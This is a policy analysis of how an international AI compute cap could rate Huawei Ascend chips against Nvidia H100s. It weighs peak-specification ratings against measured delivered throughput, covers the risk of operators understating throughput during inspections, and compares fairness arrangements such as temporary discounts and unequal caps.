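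Measured throughput can be far below peak. An inspector who saw only the first run in *SLAI T-Rex*, at 11.67% of peak, would have to allow for up to 8.6 times as much throughput. After the engineers reached 34.22%, the inspector would have to allow for only up to 2.9 times as much. Both runs were honest and give valid minimums, but the second is more informative.

Under a cap, the operator would want inspectors to witness low throughput, and it chooses the software they see. The witnessed throughput is still a valid lower bound on what the chips can deliver, but an operator acting in bad faith can make that bound so low that it is almost useless.

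### Evidence that a party can hide but not fake

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) uses the term one-sided verification for cases where someone can conceal an ability but cannot demonstrate one they lack. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Project selection with partially verifiable information*, give the example of a hiring committee that prefers sociable candidates and has to document each candidate's programming skills. The committee can leave a certificate out of a candidate's file, but it can't supply one the candidate never earned.

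They prove that people in the committee's position will report truthfully only if stronger evidence never removes an option that weaker evidence would have left open. The same reasoning applies to a cap. Let N(s) be the number of chips a party may have after showing a throughput of s H100s per chip. If its chips can really deliver t, the party can show any value up to t, and it will choose the one that allows the most chips. It will show t only if:

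N(t) ≥ N(s) for every s below t

A rule based on delivered throughput does the opposite. It sets N(s) to the cap divided by s, so the allowance shrinks as the throughput a party shows rises. Under a cap of one million H100-equivalents, a party whose chips each deliver 0.6 H100s could have 1.67 million chips if it showed 0.6, but 2.5 million if it showed 0.4. The condition holds only if the allowance is the same whatever the party shows, unless the treaty gave larger allowances to parties with faster chips, which would defeat its purpose. A ratio of peak specifications or a negotiated number that no test can change would keep the allowance fixed.

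The proof assumes that all the evidence comes from the party and that nobody can punish it for holding back. Each remedy for understating is meant to change one of these conditions.

### What an inspector has to establish

| Question | Peak performance | Delivered throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Which chip is it, and which version? | Needed | Needed |
| How many cores work, and at what clock speed? | Needed | Needed |
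| Which kernels and libraries is it running? | | Needed |
| What are the model, batch size, text length and system size? | | Needed |
| Is this the operator's best software? | | Needed |

Measuring delivered throughput doesn't replace the hardware checks. Test results from a few chips apply to the rest of a data center only if the other chips are the same version and run at the same clock speed.

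Some of the hardware checks need no new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips immediately if states gave them access. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Only three include rerunning declared workloads, and the comparison has no category for testing how fast a chip could run. An agreement built from these proposals would collect much of the information needed for a peak-based ratio.

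*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests two ways to check a manufacturer's specifications. Comparing a new chip with known ones gives an approximate answer. For a precise answer, inspectors could strip sample chips layer by layer, scan the circuits to find how many operations they can do per cycle, and measure the clock speed separately, for example from electromagnetic emissions. This would be slow and expensive, but inspectors would need to do it only once for each chip design.

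More inspection would reduce some of the errors found earlier more than others. The error in an Ascend chip's peak is 29% to 43% when inspectors don't know the chip's version, and falls to about 3% once they identify it, provided that the chip runs as declared. Throughput is harder to establish, since one Ascend system's throughput changed almost threefold without any change to the chips. A slow program gives only a lower bound on what a system can deliver, and watching it for longer would only measure that bound more precisely.

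Better monitoring technology would not remove this limit, because even a perfect log of every operation would not record what a chip could have done with another program. Experts also disagree about whether verification can be built into AI hardware at all. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that the most optimistic expect it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

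### What a power meter can add

A power meter sits outside the chip, so inspectors can protect it from the operator. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work could escape a meter that is perfectly accurate and tamper-proof. They start from this relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter measures only total energy. Energy per operation varies with the kind of work, so the same reading could come from many different amounts of computation.

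On Nvidia's A100, undeclared work could amount to as much as 1.16 times the machine's peak capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the undeclared work may use a faster format. This worst case combines separate assumptions in the operator's favor, but a schedule designed to produce misleading meter readings still hides at least 0.41 of that peak capacity. If inspectors can also rerun the declared work under the conditions they observed, the limit falls to 0.059 in the most restricted case.

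An uncertainty of 6% would be good enough for checking many declarations, but the calculation is about extra work done alongside the declared work. It would not detect a chip that runs an inefficient program during a rating test, because that chip does no extra work. Kimpson and colleagues use the published peak as the limit on how fast undeclared work could run, because it is the only rate the inspector knows.

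### Programs written by the rival

If each side may write programs for the other's chips, as suggested earlier for benchmarks, the evidence no longer comes only from the chips' owner. AI agents have made such programs less work to write. *ForgeTrain*'s agents beat existing training software by 4.7% to 33.2% on all seven combinations of model and chip tested, with the largest gain for a small model on Ascend chips.

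A good program is also valuable to the chip's owner, which complicates the incentives. Suppose American engineers found a way to make Ascend chips 20% faster on the reference workload. Revealing the program would raise the Ascend's rating and reduce the number of chips China could have by a sixth. If China had been hiding equally fast software, its real computing power would also fall by a sixth. If it had no such software, the new program would make up for the lost chips, and China would keep both the program and the same total computing power. The American side could not know beforehand which case applied.

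The engineers could keep the program secret by running it on a sealed machine and revealing only the score. China would then have to accept a rating without a way to check that the program did the work correctly. Either way, the method exposes hidden software only up to the level the rival can match.

### A neutral laboratory

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Shavit's earlier proposal for a neutral cluster that both sides trust and could use to run their checks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions the similar idea of data centers that the parties build and secure together. Baker and colleagues list small clusters of this kind among the infrastructure that still has to be built.

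Such a cluster could rerun a program to confirm its results. Rating chips would be harder, because the laboratory would also have to write fast programs for both chip families and obtain a supply of each new chip either company released.

The laboratory would also handle each side's best kernels and perhaps its unreleased chips. Confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips, offers some protection by letting two parties run code both have reviewed on data neither reveals to the other. But the UN board doubts that it would withstand every state's capabilities. Each party would also have to trust the chip that provides the protection, which is difficult if its rival's industry designed it.

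A laboratory's result is still a lower bound on what a chip can deliver, but nobody has deliberately lowered it. If the laboratory's engineers fell short of each chip's achievable throughput by the same proportion, the errors would cancel in the ratio. They would probably fall further short on Ascend, because experienced CANN programmers are scarcer than experienced CUDA programmers.

### The best result from any source

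The cheapest remedy is to rate each chip by the highest credible utilization anyone has reported, whether in an inspection, a customer's test or a published paper. Baker and colleagues propose something similar for a related problem. Their inspectors would know how many chips an operator has and how much work it declared, and would need to find out whether that work explains all the chip time:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed MFU)

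Assuming a low MFU makes it easier for an operator to hide undeclared work. If inspectors assume 40% and the operator reaches 50%, the declared work appears to need 25% more chip time than it took. The operator could then use a fifth of the chips' time for undeclared work. Inspectors should therefore assume a high MFU, based on the best known results for similar work or on theoretical models. Possible values range from below 1% to about 90%.

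The method can set ratings using results that are already public. For example, the utilization ratio of 0.92 between Pangu Ultra and *Deep Ignorance* would make a 910C worth 0.73 H100s. For a treaty, the parties would need more similar runs and one method of counting operations.

Published results raise no secrecy problem, but a rating based on the best of them would overrate the chips of honest operators with worse software. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side could help these operators reach the assumed efficiency, possibly for payment. They acknowledge that this would be technology transfer, but they expect limited gains because training runs already commonly reach about half of peak. The Shenzhen result suggests that the gains could be much larger on new MoE models, and the United States would be reluctant to provide that help.

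The remaining gap is undisclosed software. Public results would probably lag behind private ones, and *ForgeTrain*'s gains give an idea of how much a private program can add even on models that already have good software.

### A tighter upper bound

Inspectors can also narrow the gap from above, without relying on anyone's software. In their benchmark for Ascend kernels, Gao and colleagues calculate the shortest time in which a 910B could complete each task. They divide the work among six kinds of unit in the chip: one for matrix operations, one for vector operations and four that move data. As with the roofline limit, the slowest one determines the total:

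shortest possible time = longest time any unit needs, with the best possible division of the work

The calculation assumes that every unit runs at its peak rate, that all the work overlaps perfectly and that starting a kernel takes no time. No real program can run faster than this if the specifications are correct.

Data movement sets the limit in 63% of the benchmark's 1,060 test cases, vector operations in 26% and matrix operations in 11%. Peak matrix performance would therefore be a very loose upper bound for most of the cases. But these percentages weight every test case equally, and large matrix multiplications take up much more of a language model's running time than most other operations.

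An agreement could compare the shortest possible times in which an Ascend and an Nvidia chip could run a fixed list of operations. This ratio would include the effect of memory bandwidth, which a ratio of peak arithmetic ignores, and an operator could not change it by running slow software. Inspectors would have to verify more specifications, including the sizes of the chip's internal memories, but these are also fixed in the hardware. The calculation leaves out communication between chips. It also assumes that programmers can come equally close to the limit on both chips, so it would not correct for CANN's immaturity.

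### Correcting a rating later

A treaty could also raise a chip's rating whenever someone finds a higher throughput. Goel and Hann-Caruthers contrast their model with others in which the person in charge can check a claim afterwards and punish a lie. Being able to raise the rating later would give inspectors some of that power.

Changing only the future rating would let a party keep what it had already gained. In the earlier example, the party that showed 0.4 instead of 0.6 had 50% more chips than it should have. The treaty could deduct the extra chip-hours from the party's future allowance. If the party expected a 50% chance of discovery, the deduction would have to be twice the excess just to cancel the expected gain.

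However, a higher throughput may only reflect newer software, in which case there is no earlier excess to deduct. Making a deduction after every improvement would penalize honest engineering, while limiting deductions to cases where throughput was deliberately understated would require proof that the faster software existed at the time of the test.

That proof would probably have to come from people. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit a building that the inspectors have secured, so that a private conversation there would attract no attention. They also point to financial rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting fines. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees who might report a violation, but far fewer would need to know that a faster kernel library existed. Baker and colleagues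 question how well such programs would work if the people involved were few and loyal.

Inspectors would also need throughput records from ordinary operation, which could reveal what a laboratory is training and how efficiently. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects states to resist verification that leaks strategic information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips, at least at first, so throughput records would be less of an added intrusion than under a treaty that only counted chips.

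### Whether companies would reveal the truth anyway

One objection is that chipmakers can understate performance only so far, because they need to show high performance to attract buyers. Outsiders know how well Ascend chips can perform largely from results Huawei chose to publish, including the 52% utilization for Pangu Ultra and the inference results for the 910C. Its kernel benchmark comes with public specifications, reference programs and test cases for 53 operations, and the company plans an online leaderboard for the fastest code.

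These publications already set a minimum for the delivered throughput of the 910 series, and DeepSeek's inference code does the same for the Ascend 950. The United States should now repeat the tests on whichever of these chips it can get.

But a treaty would change what companies publish. Under a cap of one million H100-equivalents, a paper that raised the 910C's accepted ratio by 10%, from 0.59 to 0.65, would reduce China's allowance by about 150,000 chips. The Chinese government would have a strong reason to ask Huawei not to publish, and Huawei could still show its results privately to Chinese customers. The American government would have the same reason to keep new results for Nvidia's chips unpublished.

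Secrecy would make it harder for Huawei to catch up with CUDA, because open code attracts the outside developers it needs. Sales outside China would also make it harder to understate the chips' throughput, since customers there could measure it. Even so, public evidence would be weaker for new chips, for which the parties would most need it, than for chips that were on sale before the treaty.

Commercial pressure also does little to stop an operator from understating throughput in an official test. The operator loses almost nothing by doing so, because it can slow the chips during the test and run them at full speed the rest of the time.

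### Hidden capacity in the hardware

A manufacturer can also understate peak performance, by disabling working cores or locking the clock at a low speed. In the earlier Ascend 910B4 example, the true peak was 44% above the declared one. That is a serious error, but much smaller than the threefold change in delivered throughput.

| | Can the owner reverse it? | What could inspectors find? |
|---|---|---|
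| Permanently disabled cores | No | Unused cores on a sample chip, and evidence that they can't be restored |
| Cores disabled in firmware | Yes, with an update | Unused cores on a sample chip |
| Clock locked in firmware | Yes, within the limits of power and cooling | A later change in clock speed or firmware |
| Slow software | Yes, by loading another program | A faster run, if one ever comes to light |

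Permanently disabled cores don't help a party cheat, because the chip has less capacity without them. To account for disabled cores that could be re-enabled, the treaty could count every core on the die unless the manufacturer proved that it was permanently disabled. Inspectors would then not have to judge anyone's intentions. The rule would overrate a chip with defective cores if the manufacturer lacked that proof, but the manufacturer could avoid this by disabling them in a way that inspectors can verify.

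A locked clock is harder to judge than a disabled core. The parties could rate the chip at the highest speed it sustained in a supervised test and then check that its firmware stayed the same. Secure boot, which checks firmware when the chip starts, could help. But the chip's designer normally supplies the reference that the firmware is checked against, and Baker and colleagues warn that a company might collude with its own government. They suggest the two sides could create the reference together.

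Hiding hardware also reduces a chip's usable capacity, which slow test software does not. A chip with 25 working cores that runs on only 20 loses a fifth of its capacity until someone enables the rest. If the owner enables them, inspectors can find the change by checking the clock speed, active cores or firmware on randomly chosen chips.

A single run above the declared peak would also show that the declared figure is false, as in the export tests described earlier, because better software cannot raise a chip's throughput above its true peak.

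## Fairness: who gains under each measure

Suppose an agreement lets the United States and China each have one million H100-equivalents. The United States fills its allowance with H100s. China fills its own with Ascend 950s, which have about half an H100's peak performance, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). As in the earlier example, we assume that H100s run at 40% of their peak and Ascends at 30%.

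Under a peak rating, an Ascend counts as half an H100, so China can have two million Ascends. Each Ascend does 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.375 times the work of an H100, so under a delivered rating it counts as 0.375 H100s and China can have about 2.67 million.

| Rating | Ascends allowed | Work at 30% utilization (H100s) | Work at 40% utilization (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 2,000,000 | 750,000 | 1,000,000 |
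| Delivered | 2,670,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,330,000 |

The American fleet does the work of one million H100s in every case. A peak rating therefore leaves China a quarter short until its software catches up. A delivered rating makes the fleets equal at first, but once Ascends also reach 40%, the Chinese fleet does a third more work than the cap intends. In general:

work done / cap = current utilization ratio / utilization ratio in the agreement

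China's compute as a multiple of its cap is the actual ratio of Ascend's utilization to Nvidia's, divided by the ratio in the agreement. The agreed ratio is 1 under a peak-based agreement and 0.75 under the delivered rating here. Under the delivered rating, if software later raises Ascend's utilization, China would exceed its cap by the gain divided by the utilization in the agreement. A rise from 30% to 40% would put China a third over its cap, and closing half the gap would put it a sixth over. If the parties used 0.45, the lowest ratio from the large MoE training runs, and Ascend then caught up completely, China would have 2.2 times its cap.

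The two measures differ by 670,000 Ascends in this example, but the gap shrinks if China also owns Nvidia chips. The think tank CNAS (2026) calculates that the January 2026 export rule could let China buy up to 850,000 H200s. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100 and runs CUDA, so both measures would give it about the same rating. If China bought all 850,000, it would have 150,000 H100-equivalents left for Ascends, enough for 300,000 chips under a peak rating or 400,000 under a delivered one.

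### The case for crediting weaker software

If an agreement is meant to keep two states level, equal caps should give them equal capability. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses ways to assure states that no rival will get too far ahead in AI, including a cap on total data center computing power. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says he wants companies in several countries to have roughly equivalent AI capabilities. Neither source proposes an allowance for software, but one would serve these goals, because a fleet's contribution to AI depends on the work its chips do.

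A delivered rating would not fit every aim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, so a slow fleet is an advantage. The two fleets in the example together do the work of 1.75 million H100s under a peak rating, compared with 2 million under a delivered rating and 2.33 million once Ascend catches up.

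China could also argue that American export controls caused part of the gap, though this is more convincing for hardware than for software. The controls keep China's chip manufacturers from buying the most advanced machines, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips have about twice the transistor density as a result. But a peak rating already accounts for that difference by counting an Ascend as half an H100. The software gap has an older cause, since Huawei first released CANN in 2018, 11 years after CUDA. Epoch AI also thinks the controls may be helping CANN improve by pushing more work onto Ascend.

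American chip sales may do more than the controls to hold CANN back, because Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. U.S. Representative John Moolenaar's discussion draft of the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026) proposes to limit rivals' chip production partly by crowding their home markets with American hardware. If Congress adopted that policy, China could fairly say that the United States had tried to take away Ascend's users. Some of the utilization gap also comes from hardware differences that a peak rating doesn't measure, such as link bandwidth. According to Epoch AI, this is 0.4 terabytes per second for each chip in Huawei's 384-chip system and 0.9 for each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack.

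Finally, a government will not sign a deal it feels cheated by. *MAD problem* (2026) cites Tong Zhao, an arms control expert, who says Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. According to *MAD problem*, China's experience of "unequal treaties" in the 19th century has also made its officials wary of deals that might lock the country into second place. At talks in Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that Beijing will regard any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control, which it distrusts.

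However, a software allowance may matter little to China's decision. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, estimate that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much AI computing power as China. In the example, an equal cap under a peak rating would cut that lead to 1.33 times. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) similarly argues that an enforced tie would favor China because China is losing the race. Kokotajlo suspects that Chinese leaders would refuse a deal today because they think time is on their side, in which case a third more Ascends would not change their minds.

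An allowance could even embarrass China, because the treaty would officially rate Huawei's newest chip at little more than a third of an American chip from 2022. Huawei's competitors would quote that rating to Huawei's customers.

### The case against

The main objection is that software can improve within months, while a chip stays in use for years. In the fleet example, China would still own the extra 670,000 Ascends after better software had removed the reason for allowing them.

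Utilization also depends on effort, including how many engineers a government chooses to assign to kernels. Under a rating based on delivered throughput, a government that assigns fewer is allowed more chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that hardware caps don't limit improvements in algorithms, so a state with more efficient algorithms gets more out of the same total, but they don't suggest giving extra chips to the state with worse algorithms. An American negotiator could ask why China should get extra chips for slow kernels but not for inefficient model designs.

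One answer is that CANN comes with the chip, so every Ascend owner starts with the same handicap, whereas an efficient model design can work on either family of chips. But large developers increasingly write their own kernels, as DeepSeek has done for the Ascend 950, which makes it harder to separate the chip's software from its owner's skill.

A discount would also reward China for delaying software improvements. Suppose it could raise Ascend utilization from 30% to 35% before the parties set the rating. If it waited until afterwards, it could have 2.67 million Ascends instead of 2.29 million. It would give up a seventh of its Ascend throughput for perhaps a few months, in return for 17% more chips for as long as the rating lasted. It would lose even less by hiding the faster software, since a test shows only the minimum a chip can do.

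### Power, price and chip supply

The two countries differ in cost as well as software. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 $40,000. A B300 counts as 2.27 H100s by its 16-bit peak, so the United States could fill its cap with 440,000 B300s for about $18 billion. Two million Ascends would cost China $40 billion, and the 2.67 million allowed under a delivered-throughput rating would cost $53 billion. These figures leave out buildings and electricity. The two chips have the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so China's disadvantage is smaller on work that depends on memory.

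The United States has its own disadvantage in electricity. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) ranks China ahead in energy and describes power supply and transmission as the main constraint on data center growth outside China. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes SemiAnalysis as saying that China is short of chips but not of power. If China asked for an allowance for its software, the United States could ask for an allowance for chips that sit idle waiting for a grid connection.

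China would gain nothing from a higher limit until Huawei had produced enough chips to fill the cap. The extra 670,000 Ascends amount to about 330,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce around one million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it relies on high-bandwidth memory from Chinese manufacturers. At that rate, the extra chips would take about four months to produce.

Crediting software but not price, power or supply therefore needs a reason. The best one is that price, power and supply determine whether a country can reach the same cap as its rival, while weak software lowers utilization and so reduces the work the country gets even at the cap.

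But that difference lasts only as long as the software gap. China can improve CANN with time and money, just as it can buy more chips or the United States can build more power plants. The argument is therefore much stronger for a temporary allowance than a permanent one.

### How each side's interests could change

China gains from a delivered rating only while Ascend utilization is lower than Nvidia's on the reference workload. The table applies utilization ratios to the Ascend 950 in the example, but the three measured ratios come from tests of older Ascend chips, so the chip counts are illustrative.

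| Reference workload | Utilization ratio | Ascends allowed under a delivered rating |
|---|---|---|
| Large MoE training, lowest estimate | 0.45 | 4.4 million |
| Assumed workload in the fleet example | 0.75 | 2.7 million |
| Training a 1B model with AI-written software | 0.91 | 2.2 million |
| Large matrix multiplication | 1.17 | 1.7 million |

A peak rating allows China two million chips in every row. If negotiators chose large matrix multiplication as the workload, China would get 300,000 fewer chips by insisting on delivered throughput. Choosing decode could reduce China's allowance even more, because the 950DT has more memory bandwidth than the H100. A Chinese government that expected CANN to catch up soon might prefer a peak rating from the start, since it would never have to let inspectors test its software.

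American policy has so far relied on specifications. The U.S. House draft would count rivals' hardware by processing power, link bandwidth and memory, without measuring its performance on any workload. In a treaty, the United States might prefer peak ratings because inspectors can check them more easily, or because using them would leave China with less usable computing power.

Peak specifications would favor the United States in a treaty, but they work against it in the same draft's rule on exports because they understate how useful American chips would be to China. The draft would allow sales of American chips with up to 110% of the performance of the best chip that China makes in quantity. An Nvidia chip with 110% of an Ascend 950's peak would do 47% more work than the Ascend at the assumed utilizations.

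American experts have also used arguments that would help China under a cap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* defends chip controls partly by citing DeepSeek's reported finding that an Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. Under a cap of one million H100-equivalents, that ratio would let China have 1.67 million 910Cs, compared with 1.27 million if the ratio were based on peak performance. The 60% figure comes without test settings, but China could point out that American supporters of the controls had already accepted it.

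The United States could also claim a discount for weak software. A modern American fleet would be mostly B300s, whose software is newer than the H100's. Beam's developers reached 21% utilization on B300s, while Nvidia's engineers reached 37% on H100s with DeepSeek-V3. If the comparison were fair, a B300 would count as 1.29 H100s instead of 2.27, and the United States could have about 780,000 B300s instead of 440,000. The models and counting methods differed, so the true discount is probably smaller. Still, a rule that discounted chips for weak software would apply to every new chip, and Nvidia releases new chips often.

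### A discount that expires

The parties could start from peak ratings and negotiate a temporary discount for Ascend chips. Nobody appears to have published such a proposal. Of the eight AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two set a strict limit on processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second (the peak speed of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s). Their table lists no software adjustment for either agreement.

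Suppose the discount started at 20% and fell by five percentage points a year:

| Years after signature | H100-equivalents per Ascend | Ascends allowed | Work if utilization stays at 30% (H100s) | Work if utilization reaches 40% by year 2 (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 2,500,000 | 940,000 | 940,000 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 2,220,000 | 830,000 | 1,110,000 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2,000,000 | 750,000 | 1,000,000 |

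This resembles the schedule of automatic increases described earlier, but it starts from a bargain instead of a test that could be manipulated. Both sides would cite published utilization figures in the negotiation, and neither would have to accept the other's. If Ascends reached 40% utilization right after signing, the overshoot would be 25%, compared with a third under a permanent delivered rating. If CANN stopped improving, China would end up a quarter short, as under a peak rating.

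The end of the schedule is the hardest part. If China had used its full allowance, it would have to retire 500,000 Ascends over four years. It might instead demand an extension, which would reward it for having fallen behind schedule.

A growing cap would solve this. If the cap rose by 25% over the four years, or a little under 6% a year, China could keep all 2.5 million Ascends when the discount ended. Some proposals would allow much faster growth. Kokotajlo describes one in which computing power could double every year, and under such a cap the end of a 20% discount would hardly matter. If an agreement were meant to freeze computing power, the parties would need to list at the start which chips to retire and when.

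### Unequal caps

The parties could give China a larger cap instead of discounting the Ascend's rating. If every chip were rated at peak and China's cap were 1.33 million H100-equivalents, China could have 2.67 million Ascends, the same number as under a delivered rating. The parties would not have to agree on how good CANN is, and the extra third could equally compensate for expensive chips.

A larger cap would cover every kind of chip. If China filled it with H200s, it could immediately do the work of 1.33 million H100s, without any improvement in Huawei's CANN software. The United States could prevent this by reserving the additional 330,000 H100-equivalents for Ascends. The reserve would also need an end date, or China would permanently have more computing power than intended once CANN caught up.

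The United States is more likely to ask for the larger cap for itself. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030, so an equal cap would take away a lead the United States could otherwise keep. Moolenaar's draft would make it American policy to stop any foreign adversary from approaching parity in AI hardware, and would generally deny export licenses that would bring rivals' total above 5% of the American total. His earlier plan set the limit at 10%, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*. Phillips-Robins and Tan would aim for an American advantage of 8 or 9 to 1.

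These are ideas for export policy, which the United States can set alone, and China has not agreed to any of them. Still, the software dispute is small by comparison. If all of China's chips were Ascends, a 9 to 1 advantage in peak performance would be 12 to 1 in delivered work at the assumed utilizations. To keep delivered work at 9 to 1, the caps would have to be 6.75 to 1 by peak performance. Estimates of how many chips exist have differed by more than that. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Trump administration expected Huawei to be able to make 200,000 Ascends in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Counting chips in inspections under an agreement would reduce that error, but negotiators would need to settle the caps before the first inspection.

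Naval treaties are a precedent for unequal caps. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain could each have. Japan signed, but the ratio caused lasting resentment there, and in 1934 the government gave notice that it would leave. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI has nothing like naval tonnage to count, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its capability. That is a good objection to limits on models, but a weaker one to limits on chips, which inspectors can count and whose peak performance they can largely establish. A cap based on peak performance would resemble the naval treaty, which rated ships by weight and made no allowance for a less skilled crew.

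The table compares the arrangements for the fleet in the example.

| Arrangement | What China concedes | What the United States concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal caps, peak ratings | A quarter less work than the American fleet until CANN catches up | Most of its current lead |
| Equal caps, 20% discount for four years | A shortfall if CANN improves more slowly than the schedule | Most of its lead, and an overshoot of up to 25% for a time |
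| Chinese cap a third larger, peak ratings | No shortfall at the start | All of its lead, and an overshoot of a third if CANN catches up or China uses Nvidia chips |
| American cap nine times larger, peak ratings | Any prospect of parity, and a formal second place | Only growth beyond its current advantage |

The United States gives up far more by accepting equal caps than by accepting a temporary discount on top of them, so it might offer the discount in exchange for a somewhat larger cap. With an American cap of 1.25 million H100-equivalents, a Chinese cap of one million and a 20% discount, China's fleet would initially do 75% as much work as the American fleet, the same share as under equal caps and peak ratings. China would gain only formal recognition of its software problem, and its share would fall to 60% if CANN did not improve before the discount expired.
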